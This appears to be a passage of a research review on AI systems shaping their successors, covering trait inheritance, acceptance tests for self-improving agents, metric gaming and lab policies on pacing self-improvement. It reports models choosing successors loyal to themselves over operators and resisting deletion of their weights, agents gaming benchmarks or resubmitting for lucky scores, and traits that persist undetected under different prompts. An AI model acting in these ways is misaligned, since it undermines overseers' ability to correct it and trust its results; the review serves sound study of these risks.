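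The probe's values are harder to interpret. They closely follow a power law, falling by about 7 percent each time the number of generations doubles. This curve keeps falling toward zero, but so slowly that it would still be at 0.45 at generation 100 and would need several thousand generations to fall to half its value at generation ten. No experiment of practical length could distinguish it from a curve that levels off.

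### When behaviour and probe disagree

All the students trained with Qwen's default system prompt, a short instruction that precedes the user's message. When Vo and colleagues left the system prompt empty, the students in generation ten mentioned owls in none of 180 answers, but the probe was still positive for every prompt, at a quarter to a third of the teachers' values. The original teachers still mentioned owls in most answers without the default prompt, so counting mentions remained a working measure in this setting.

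A positive probe value is weak evidence by itself, because a direction with no connection to owls also gave positive values. A failed lineage whose students never learned the preference gave positive values too, although its values fell to about zero when the system prompt was empty.

Vo and colleagues took the internal difference between a student and the original model and added it to the original model. With an empty system prompt, the original model then mentioned owls in 18.9 percent of answers. The differences from the failed lineage and from a chain with no owl teacher had no such effect. The student could therefore still carry the preference without showing it. The simplest explanation is that the students had learned to express it only in the setting they trained in. A developer who tests a successor in a different setting could wrongly conclude that the trait is gone.

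### Restarting from the base or continuing

The main designs differ in what each generation learns from and where it starts:

| Training data | Each generation starts from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predecessor's answers (Roe and colleagues) | the original model | mostly steady or weaker |
| Predecessor's documents (Roe and colleagues) | the original model | growth in 12 of 270 trials |
| Predecessor's documents (Roe and colleagues) | the previous generation | no significant growth |
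| Preference for the latest model's answers (Roe and colleagues) | the original model | little or no growth |
| Preference for the latest model's answers (Roe and colleagues) | the previous generation | reliable growth for most traits |
| Predecessor's filtered numbers (Vo and colleagues) | the original model | slow decay over ten generations |

Restarting each generation from the same base model provides a fixed reference. It removes whatever the previous generation had stored in its weights, so a trait survives only if the training data restore it. For the owl preference, the retention ratio corresponds to the factor a. It was below 1 on average, and each generation inherited somewhat less than the one before. The preference still survived ten restarts, so restarting removes a trait slowly when the data keep carrying it. Restarting also doesn't remove flaws in the base model, which return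 each time.

Continuing from the previous weights provides no such reference, but traits still don't always grow. Continual training on documents did not amplify any trait significantly. With supervised fine-tuning, hopelessness behaved much the same whether each cycle restarted or continued. Traits grew reliably when the weights carried over and the training data also pushed in the same direction every cycle, as in continual DPO, where the latest model's answers were always preferred to the original model's. This resembles the theoretical case in which users' tastes follow the model, where proofs also show that reference data can prevent lock-in.

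The results partly support the distillation model of Yi and colleagues. The model predicts that the first teacher's influence fades when every student starts afresh, which fits most of the experiments. It also predicts that small tendencies can grow when students inherit parameters, but only the preference training results fit this prediction.

Preference training is also the design closest to common practice, since companies update deployed models using feedback from their users. Roe and colleagues recommend limiting how many consecutive DPO cycles build on each other. They also suggest monitoring traits that users tend to reward, such as excessive agreement.

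### How far the results reach

The largest model in these experiments had 70 billion parameters, and the continual preference runs used a model with 4 billion. The training sets were tiny compared with those of leading developers. Larger samples would reduce random drift, but not a shared bias.

The owl study covers one strong, harmless preference in one model, and the researchers chose two of the three lineages because their teachers produced many usable lists. Across eight teachers that differed only in their random seeds, between 1.5 and 96.5 percent of the lists passed the filter. The failed lineage had only 444 lists left. When Vo and colleagues gave a student just 444 lists from a successful teacher, its owl mentions fell from 36.7 to 3.9 percent. The decay rates measured in these three lineages may therefore not be typical. The researchers also trained only a small add-on to the network,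 and they cite work by Nief and colleagues in which subliminal learning disappeared when all the parameters were trained.

In both studies, researchers planted the traits and made them easy to recognize. A distortion that arises by itself may be weaker and fade sooner, or it may improve test scores, in which case selection would favour it. The researchers also measured only what models say in single replies. Reckless financial advice in such a reply does not establish that the model pursues a different goal over many steps.

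In these chains, the researchers decided which questions to ask, which answers to keep and which model's answers to prefer. No model chose a goal for its successor. The experiments therefore measure what one model passes to the next through imitation and preference training. They cannot show what a model would do if it controlled those choices, though other experiments have begun to test this.

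## Experiments: tests that decide whether a successor is accepted

In these chains, every student replaced its teacher, regardless of what it had learned. When agents rewrite their own prompts and code, a candidate usually takes over only if it scores well enough on an acceptance test. The test can stop a bad successor before later generations build on it. But choosing by score also favours candidates whose scores overstate their performance, and a designer who tries many candidates will find some like this.

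### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose a designer tests 100 candidates. Their true quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the test adds independent noise of the same size. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 scores is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 3.5. Half the variance in the scores comes from noise, so on average half of the winner's score does too, and its true quality is about 1.8.

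The test is unbiased, since a candidate picked at random would get the right score on average. The overstatement comes from selecting the highest scorer. Averaging four measurements of each candidate would halve the noise, and the winner would then score about 2.8, with a true value of 2.2. Testing 10,000 candidates once each would find a better winner, with a true value of about 2.7, but its score would be about 5.4.

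Overestimating the top-scoring candidate matters most once the current system is good and most changes make it worse. If the average candidate is 3 points worse than the current system, the top scorer of 100 scores about 0.5 points better but is actually about 1.2 points worse. A designer who accepts any candidate that scores higher than the current system would install it.

### Fresh noise and lasting blind spots

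A second test with fresh noise would show that luck had raised the winner's score, because its average would drop from 3.5 to 1.8. If the error instead comes from a flaw in the test, such as extra credit for confident wording, repeating the test wouldn't reveal it, because the winner would score 3.5 every time.

The difference between fresh noise and a blind spot grows over generations. Suppose each generation makes 100 variants of the current system, with the same spread of quality and error as before, and keeps the one with the highest score. True quality rises by about 1.8 per generation in both cases. With fresh noise, the latest winner's score is always about 1.8 too high, because its successors don't inherit the error. With a blind spot, they inherit whatever inflated the score, and the overstatement reaches about 18 after ten generations. In the inequality e(k+1) ≤ a·e(k) + b, a is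 0 for the noise and 1 for the blind spot. Averaging over generations cancels errors that change sign, but it doesn't reduce an error that stays the same.

True quality can fall while the test score rises in every round. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves this for a test with a time limit. For example, a program might be able to solve all 100 tasks in a test, but too slowly to finish any in time. Each update makes it fast on one task and breaks it on another. After 50 updates, the test score has risen from 0 to 50, while the number of tasks the program can solve at all has fallen from 100 to 50. This happens even though the measurements contain no noise and nobody is trying to cheat.

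### TRUST: betting on each candidate

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) tested ways to decide whether to accept updates in agents that revise themselves without retraining. A solver, a language model with editable instructions, attempts tasks. A proposer reads the solver's past results and suggests a change to its reasoning rules, choice of source material, memory or workflow. An acceptance test then compares the changed solver with the current one.

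The simplest test, called greedy, accepts any successor with a higher score. In one run on programming problems, the proposer suggested having the solver finish once its program appeared to pass the first example in the problem statement. On 40 validation problems, four scores rose, two fell and 34 stayed the same. The average rose from 60.5 to 64.5 percent, so the greedy test accepted the change. On 300 unseen problems, the average fell from 75.07 to 67.00 percent. One unseen problem was to find the smallest and largest possible number of days off in a Martian year. The changed solver's program was right on the first example, a year of 14 days, but wrong on the second, a year of two days.

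Gao and colleagues' method, TRUST, limits the false evolution rate, the expected share of accepted updates that make the solver worse by at least a chosen tolerance. In the main experiments, the tolerance was 10 percentage points and the limit was 30 percent.

TRUST measures evidence with e-values, which work like a gambler's bankroll. The bankroll starts at 1, and on each validation task the test bets part of it that the candidate is less than 10 points worse. The test accepts the candidate as soon as the bankroll reaches 1/α. If the candidate is at least 10 points worse, the bankroll cannot grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

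For example, suppose the test always bets half the bankroll. A task that only the candidate solves multiplies the bankroll by about 1.61, and a task that only the current solver solves halves it. A tie multiplies it by about 1.06, because even a tie is weak evidence against a 10-point loss. Six wins and 34 ties would bring the bankroll to about 110. The harmful programming update would end at about 9. (TRUST actually averages the results of four bet sizes and adds a correction for reused tasks.)

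By default, TRUST divides the 30 percent error budget equally among 30 rounds and sets α to a round's share, 0.01, times one more than the number of updates accepted so far. The first acceptance therefore needs a bankroll of 100. After four acceptances, the next needs only 20, because one mistake would then be a smaller fraction of the accepted updates. A language model can raise or lower a round's share of the budget after reading the proposal, and the guarantee holds even if the model's judgement is poor.

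The experiments covered three benchmarks (questions that combine several Wikipedia articles, reading comprehension and programming) and two language models, with five runs of 30 rounds in each of the six settings. Gao and colleagues also tried two stricter approaches. *PACE* (2026) uses similar bets but limits the risk of each decision separately. The Statistical Gödel Machine limits the chance of making even one mistake in the whole run. The averages over the six settings were:

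| Acceptance test | Accepted updates that brought no improvement | Improving candidates accepted | Largest drop during a run (points) | Final gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 45.59% | 50.6% | 4.963 | 23.6 |
| *PACE* | 1.1% | 8.4% | 0.01 | 22.4 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine (better version) | 0% | 0.6% | 0 | 2.8 |
| TRUST | 2.78% | 14.3% | 0.047 | 24.84 |

TRUST greatly reduced the number of bad updates, but its final gain was only 1.2 points above that of the greedy test, which finished ahead in two of the six settings. The greedy test also accepted many more good updates, which seem to have repaired most of the damage from the bad ones. The starting point also favoured cautious tests, because the researchers had planted obvious flaws in the first solver, such as an instruction to answer every question with the first title it saw, and a few large repairs could bring much of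 the possible gain.

The guarantee is much weaker than these results. It allows 30 percent of accepted updates to lower performance by 10 points or more, and it doesn't limit smaller losses. Five accepted updates that each lost 9 points would lower performance by 45 points, and none would count as false. But in the one setting where Gao and colleagues varied the tolerance, TRUST rejected every update when the tolerance was zero.

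### What happens when the test data run out

Each round drew 40 tasks from a pool of 200, so each task came up about six times on average in 30 rounds. The proposer saw the results, so later candidates could fit those particular tasks. TRUST's guarantee assumes that this advantage is small. For the guarantee to hold in the main experiments, a candidate that is really 10 points worse must still score at least 8 points worse, on average, on reused tasks. Gao and colleagues chose this 2-point allowance themselves and leave open how to estimate the right value from data.

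The advantage was far larger in a stress test that used the same 20 questions to propose changes and to validate them, with a greedy test. By the tenth round, the gain on those questions had reached 24.44 points. The gain on 100 unseen questions peaked at 5.06 points after the first round and ended at −2.15 points.

In one accepted update, the agent stored the correct answer to a question about a Lady Gaga album. The word "album" alone then made it retrieve this memory for an unrelated question, which changed how it selected sources and led it to omit a paragraph it needed. Scores fell on thirteen of the unseen questions and rose on none. Repeating the original test would have confirmed the improvement every time, because the agent had stored the answer. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, makes the general point that fresh randomness in the judge does not fix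 overfitting to a reused benchmark.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the assumption by telling the proposer only which candidate won, if any, and not any scores. Later candidates can then depend on the test data only through the sequence of decisions, and the possible sequences can be counted. With eight candidates per round, for example, there are 2,304 ways to accept two updates in the first nine rounds. The method divides its error budget among all possible sequences, so the guarantee holds whichever one occurs.

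In 200-round experiments, a language model tuned a program that classifies forest cover. The share of false acceptances was zero with the acceptance test, compared with up to 20.7 percent under other methods, and final performance was within 0.04 points of the best alternative.

This protection requires a lot of data. Suppose two systems disagree on 10 percent of tasks and the designer accepts a 5 percent chance of any false acceptance. By Sun and colleagues' formula, a test with 10,000 tasks can reliably detect an improvement of about 2 points in the tenth round, after two acceptances. With 200 tasks, the improvement would have to be about 14 points, but systems that disagree on only 10 percent of tasks can differ by at most 10 points.

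### When guaranteed gains add up

A change that fixes failures can also break things that used to work. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, address this with a two-part test. A harness is the set of prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model. A new harness must add at least τ to the overall average through better results on tasks the agent fails, and results on tasks it already solves may change by at most δ on average. If the agent fails a share Z of its tasks, the new harness improves the average by at least

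Δ = τ − (1−Z)δ

less an allowance for measurement error. With Z = 0.3, τ = 0.05 and δ = 0.03, this is 0.029, or about 0.02 if each measured quantity can be off by 0.005.

Cai and colleagues prove that these guaranteed gains add up. Let βₖ be the largest probability that step k accepts a candidate whose gain falls short of its guarantee. Then with probability at least 1 − (β₁ + β₂ + …), the last agent beats the first by at least the sum of the guaranteed gains. For example, ten accepted updates, each with Δ = 0.02 and β = 0.005, would give a total gain of at least 0.2 with at least 95 percent probability.

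The total change is the sum of the individual changes, and the chance that any guarantee fails is at most the sum of the individual chances of failure. Both statements hold even when the steps depend on one another, as they will here, because each agent proposes changes based on its own history.

The theorem requires the reward and the mix of tasks to stay the same, although an extension subtracts a penalty if the mix changes. The designer also has to refresh the reference data after every acceptance, because the new agent fails on different tasks. If the number of generations is unlimited, the error probability allowed for each test must shrink fast enough to keep the total small, so each test needs more evidence.

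An accepted update can change the conditions in which the agent works. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) widens the margin of error when the current agent's results start to shift, but does not prove that the combined procedure is safe.

The two-part test also cannot confirm further improvement once the agent gets good enough. For example, if a task counts as 1 when the agent succeeds and 0 when it fails, δ is 0.03, and measurement errors total 0.02, the test stops working once the agent fails on fewer than about 5 percent of tasks. Cai and colleagues propose a different rule that can confirm further improvement by measuring each candidate's actual losses. They also construct a case in which a successful update leaves the agent unable to generate another qualifying change.

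### Comparing with the last system or the first

TRUST and the two-part test compare each candidate with the current system. This makes sense for performance, because a candidate that only had to beat the first system could lose everything gained since. But losses within the tolerance can accumulate, and so can measurement errors. If each comparison between neighbouring generations is typically off by 1 point and the errors are independent, adding up the comparisons over 100 generations gives an estimate of the total change that is typically off by 10 points. An equally accurate test comparing the last system directly with the first would typically be off by only 1 point.

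Sahoo and colleagues measured drift from the initial model in their 189 tasks for a similar reason. Fluctuations between neighbouring rounds could hide a long-term trend. Suppose a model's answers move by 0.05 in the same direction every round. The drift from the initial model would cross the alarm threshold of 0.44 in the ninth round, while the drift from the previous round would stay at 0.05.

In the experiment, average drift rose early and levelled off within about five rounds, though 68 of the 189 tasks still had an upward trend. It is hard to tell how many tasks converged, because the paper gives the share as both 27.5 and 91.5 percent.

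Distance from the first model is also a crude warning sign, because improvements increase it too. On the questions about truthfulness, average drift stayed below the threshold, but separate checks found 170 rule violations, including 91 fabrications. A designer could both measure performance against the best system so far and check specific behaviours against a standard set at the beginning.

### Changes that cost no score

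An acceptance test based on task performance cannot detect a changed goal that leaves performance the same. In the engine problem, the apparent cost of replacing an engine could rise for 60 handovers before any manager acted differently, and such a test would pass all 60. Even when behaviour changes, the test may not cover it. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) points out that programs with equally high scores can behave differently once deployed.

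Pu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Roesner and Kohno added tasks with self-signed security certificates to a benchmark for self-improving agents. In response, the agent that wrote the improvements added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark. The clean benchmark seems not to have penalized the habit enough to remove it. The Alignment Drift Hypothesis predicts this kind of persistence when developers keep selecting with the same unreliable measures.

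The agents in the TRUST, SAHOO and two-part-test work also keep the same model weights throughout, which limits how much their behaviour can change. A system that trains its successor lacks this protection unless its designers restart training from a fixed base model. Even then, hidden traits can persist, as in the owl experiments.

Even the evidence about performance is often incomplete. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving. Only 60 percent tested the result on tasks not used for selection, and 22 percent checked the results of at least two reruns of the whole process. Of the 26 studies that claimed the improvement procedure itself had got better, only four compared an earlier and a later procedure from the same starting point with the same budget.

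### How metrics lose their validity

Systems can adapt to a metric until it no longer measures what its designers intended. In one case Chen and colleagues discuss, a model was trained using its own judgements. Its judge accepted more and more of its answers, but accuracy on a hidden check did not change. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) found a judge that was useless from the start. An agent trying to raise a conversion rate claimed success in all 54 cycles, but 56 percent of its changes had no effect or made things worse.

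Metrics outside the model can fail in the same way. In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026), the software treated an object as reachable if it was within a certain distance of the robot's arm. Over many rounds, the robot learned to park at the edge of that range. Hundreds of recorded successes were within a millimetre of the limit, but the arm could not reach the object in the grasps that followed. A lift in the robot's torso would have made the top shelf reachable, but the researchers had left it out of the list of possible actions.

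This doesn't always happen, or at least not quickly. Chen and colleagues cite studies of the image benchmark ImageNet and of Kaggle's data-science competitions, which found that years of reuse led to less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts. Maier, Maier and David (2025) are more pessimistic. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, they argue that any gap between a metric and its designers' intent may become harmful under strong enough optimization, and that nobody can tell in advance how much optimization is too much. They draw on mathematical results about idealized systems, so they don't estimate how soon a particular test will fail.

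Changing the test as the system improves may help. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) evolved agents that write computer-checked proofs. Two top agents selected on a fixed set of 76 problems solved 32.0 and 26.6 percent of unseen problems. When the benchmark became harder as the agents improved, the best agent solved 45.1 percent. The fixed test stopped providing useful guidance once agents had mastered some of its problems, and later changes to the agents mostly preserved the same solutions.

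That comparison has a selection bias of its own, since the researchers tested nine agents from the changing benchmark and only two from the fixed one on the unseen problems. The best of nine would tend to outscore the best of two even if the two methods were equally good. A changing benchmark also makes scores from different generations hard to compare, so the researchers kept the unseen problems fixed and did not use them to guide the agents' evolution.

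## Experiments and field reports: AI systems that help build later ones

An acceptance test only accepts or rejects the candidates it receives. An AI model that helps build its successor may also influence what the successor learns from, whose instructions it follows and what goals it has. Researchers have asked models to make such choices in hypothetical scenarios, and have let some of them actually train other models.

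### What a model chooses for its successor

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested whether a model's description of itself affects the successor it would build. They made five versions of each of five open models. Each version learned to use "I" for something different: its weights (the trained parameters), the running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. They trained each version on 1,200 short dialogues about what the model is and when it ends. A separate model checked that the dialogues expressed no wishes, intentions or value judgements.

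In one scenario, the model has developed a more capable successor that doesn't yet have any goals, and the operator will soon retire the old model but keep a backup. The model can train the successor as its own continuation, have it put the old model's instructions above the operator's, or have it follow the operator. The average choices were:

| What "I" refers to | Own continuation | Obeys the old model first | Follows the operator |
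|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing specific (untrained) | 4% | 0% | 96% |
| Weights | 11% | 4% | 85% |
| Running process | 10% | 4% | 86% |
| Family | 48% | 8% | 43% |
| Goal | 44% | 10% | 46% |
| Preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% |

Hao and Ho attribute the split to whether the successor can count as the same self. A new model has new weights and runs as a new process, but it can belong to the same family or share the same goal.

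However, the untrained models' deference depended on the options they were given. In another scenario, where no option mentioned the operator, they gave the successor their own preferences in 98 percent of answers.

In a third scenario, the model could adjust a pool of training examples divided equally among six self-conceptions. In 67 to 88 percent of answers, the trained versions raised the share of their own self-conception from a sixth to half. The effect on a long chain of successors would depend on how each successor learns from the pool. If it adopted each self-conception with a probability equal to its share, a model that identifies with its family would pass on that self-conception about 46 percent of the time, and three times in a row about 10 percent of the time. If training favoured the self-conception with the largest share, the model's self-conception could last much longer.

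A self-conception can also make a model harder to correct. Compared with the untrained models, those that identified with their weights were 45 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to replace and delete those weights. The increase was 24 points for preferences and 8 for goals. Most versions became more willing to accept changes to things they did not identify with. In Christiano's basin-of-attraction argument, this resistance would lower the share of errors that an overseer can repair, mainly where a repair affects what the model identifies with.

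All these results come from models choosing between labelled options in written scenarios. No model had tools, access to its own weights or a real successor to train, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once. A model that picks "continuation" in a written scenario might not act on that choice in a real training run, or might lack the knowledge to do so. The models were given no examples of self-preservation, only statements about what they are, so there is less need to explain their choices as imitation of such examples.

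### AI researchers that repair other models

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents train open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters to try to fix ten known failures. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the earlier results, described a new method and submitted code for it. A monitor checked that the code used no benchmark data and no training text from a stronger model. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks.

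The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method closed on each benchmark, combining these shares with a geometric mean. A method that closed 90, 90 and 10 percent of three gaps would score 43 percent, compared with 63 percent under an ordinary average. If any benchmark failed to improve, the score was zero. These rules made it hard to succeed by fixing only the easiest problem.

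| Failure | Gap closed | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 96% | text adventures that set reward against ethics |
| Deception | 82% | new incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | tasks that require tools |
| Jailbreaks (complying with disguised harmful requests) | 67% | a new kind of disguise |
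| Social bias | 60% | stories with new occupations |
| Privacy violations | 57% | cases under a different regulation |
| Power seeking | 41% | new games from the same collection |
| Hallucination | 40% | checking summaries against sources |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | science questions |
| Sycophancy | 26% | repeated pushback from a user |

The agents never saw the held-out tests, but the top-ranked method beat the original model on all ten. Leading methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In most cases they also reduced the failure in open-ended audits, where another model invented new situations and talked to the target. The percentages in the table are somewhat too high, because each comes from the best of many attempts, typically about 150. The audits are better evidence, since nobody used them to choose the methods. Agents that optimized a single benchmark did not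 find a method that generalized.

The best methods also beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures those researchers addressed. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents could do so many times.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that the check for lost abilities was coarse. It could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop could be noise, but noise would rarely lower all ten scores. If a designer compared each repaired model only with the one before it, such losses could add up unnoticed.

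The monitors caught agents trying to cheat in 39 of 1,601 proposed methods. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which one described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Resubmission deliberately exploits the same noise that inflates a winner's score even when no agent cheats. Other agents imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported result.

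In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for a slightly stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65 percent of the gap on an audit of all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, with full alignment training, closed 72 percent. Sonnet 5's result is probably slightly too high, because it used the same audit to choose the best solution.

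The study measures one corrective step. If AI researchers could repair the same share of a failure in every generation, sycophancy would level off at nearly four times the amount each generation adds, and reward hacking would level off at close to the amount each generation adds. But the repaired models did not train successors, and nobody tested whether the repairs survived extensive later training on other tasks.

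The agents also worked only on failures that people already knew how to measure, so the results are weak evidence about the hidden errors that worry Gillen. Chen, Wen and Kirchner add that harder failures may appear only in work that lasts for days. Agents could then test far fewer repairs per generation, and alignment might improve more slowly than capability.

### What later models inherit from text

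A model can also influence its successors without anyone intending it. *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, an essay from the research organization Forethought, identifies training text written by older models as one route. Companies have a model solve problems with checkable answers, keep the correct solutions and train later models on them. These solutions may also carry the older model's attitudes, as lists of numbers carried a preference for owls. Forethought expects developers to override specific, visible habits fairly easily by adding training data against them, but broad attitudes may be harder to change.

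Later models also learn from what people and machines write about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varying only the text about AI. They asked the models to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one question, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own.

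| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, questions covered by the added documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added, with AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added, with AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Language models wrote the added documents, so this is another case of older models' text shaping a newer model. Good examples had a large effect that carried over to other questions, while the effect of bad examples was smaller and did not carry over.

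Part of the benefit survived the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on unchanged data. Even the model trained with extra bad examples ended up better aligned than the one trained on unchanged data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in later training.

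OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) found much weaker effects. OpenAI's researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, on documents from the same collection, and then on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks. On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, good examples still helped and bad ones still hurt, but by less. In ordinary chats, models trained on either kind of document did at least as well as one trained on neither. When the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

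OpenAI's researchers used about 340 million tokens (word fragments) of these documents, roughly a sixteenth of the amount in the earlier experiment, so the effect might have lasted longer with more of them. Neither team trained a second generation of models on the first generation's output. Still, the results suggest that an attitude acquired this way weakens as training continues on other material, unless each new generation is exposed to it again.

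### Rules that outlive the systems they were written for

Developers also pass on written descriptions of how their models should behave. A document can be copied exactly, unlike attitudes in training text, so it could serve as the fixed reference that many chains lack. Forethought argues that such descriptions may persist even though developers call them provisional. OpenAI, for example, writes its specification for models up to three months ahead.

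Changing a specification means getting many teams to agree again and adapting the training process. A new version may cause unexpected problems, while developers probably already know where the old one works badly. Users get used to a model's behaviour, and other companies build software that relies on it. Public expectations can also protect good rules. If people know that models are impartial about politicians, for example, they are more likely to notice and resist a change.

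Forethought worries most about a period of very rapid AI progress. Developers under pressure might keep reusing the last specification as a "safe default" until rules written for a limited assistant govern a far more capable system. In the recurrence, copying would add almost no error, but the copied rules could fit each new system less well than the one before. Forethought therefore recommends that companies prepare alternative specifications, training data and tests before they need them. The essay describes plausible mechanisms but reports no measurements, and Forethought admits that it is hard to say how strong this inertia will be.

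### How much of the loop is automated

Developers already use AI for much of the work of building AI, though people still direct most of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic's model Claude writes 80 percent of the company's code, up from less than 5 percent before the company previewed its coding tool. Anthropic says "We are not there yet" about full recursive self-improvement, which it defines as a system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor.

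AI made 91.3 percent of Google DeepMind's code changes as of September 2026, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu, in *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026). But only 11.9 percent of requests to merge changes were fully autonomous, meaning that a person gave instructions fewer than three times. In the other 88.1 percent, people set the direction, made repeated corrections or rewrote important parts.

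In October 2026, DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*). A month later, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). He used the term for AI that helps human scientists design, train and debug its successors, so the two statements conflict less than they seem to.

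People still have many chances to intervene when errors occur, but these figures do not measure how often they catch one. A person who corrects a program's structure may overlook a subtle flaw in the data it produces, and a few unreviewed changes to a training process could matter more than thousands of routine ones.

Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future AI, and the delay could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself* (The Straits Times, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, proposes laws that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Huxiu reports that he wants the law to require a delay of 60 to 90 days.

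A delay gives people time to find a model's errors before they affect a successor, though it does not make the errors smaller. Suppose that testing reveals half of the remaining serious flaws every 60 days. A 14-day wait would then reveal about 15 percent of all serious flaws, and a 90-day wait about 65 percent.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, according to a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks much more time is needed. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) doubts that a year or two will be enough to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, even if AI speeds up the research.

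### Comparing one release with the next

Developers' test results for successive models are the closest thing to public data on a real chain, but they can be hard to interpret. Suppose a new model fails to mention obstacles to its work more often than the last one did, and its developer corrects this with extra instructions in the surrounding software. The test results then improve, but the weights stay the same, so a successor trained on output produced without those instructions could still learn the habit.

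Such comparisons are only as good as the tests, and evaluation is getting harder because newer models more often recognize when someone is testing them. This matters for the classical bounds, which assume that every generation's evaluation error stays below the same ε. If the error in generation k is εₖ, the recurrence for policy iteration becomes

ℓₖ₊₁ ≤ γℓₖ + 2γεₖ/(1−γ)

where ℓₖ is the largest loss of policy k in any state. Old errors still fade by the factor γ, but the new ones keep getting larger.

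Suppose that γ is 0.9, the first policy is optimal and the first error is 0.01. If the error stays the same, the bound on the loss is 1.2 after 10 generations and 1.8 after 50. If the error grows by 5 percent per generation, the bound is 1.5 after 10 generations and 13.8 after 50. With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 10, so the bound is uninformative from generation 44 onward, although the actual loss may remain small. If the error grew at first and then levelled off, the bound would still have a limit, set by the error's final level.

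The published scores cannot show whether evaluation error is growing in this way, because they contain that error. A new model that behaves better than its predecessor only when it recognizes a test still gets a higher score.

They also cannot show what a model inherited from its predecessor, because developers may change the data, model size, training methods and surrounding software all at once between releases. To isolate the predecessor's influence, developers would have to train two successors that differ only in whether the older model's text and assistance were used. They would also need to repeat this over several generations to learn whether an inherited difference fades or grows.

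Released models are also a selected sample. If a company abandons every candidate that scores below the current model, its published scores will never fall, even if the candidates it trains are becoming harder to align. Results for the rejected candidates would reveal this trend.
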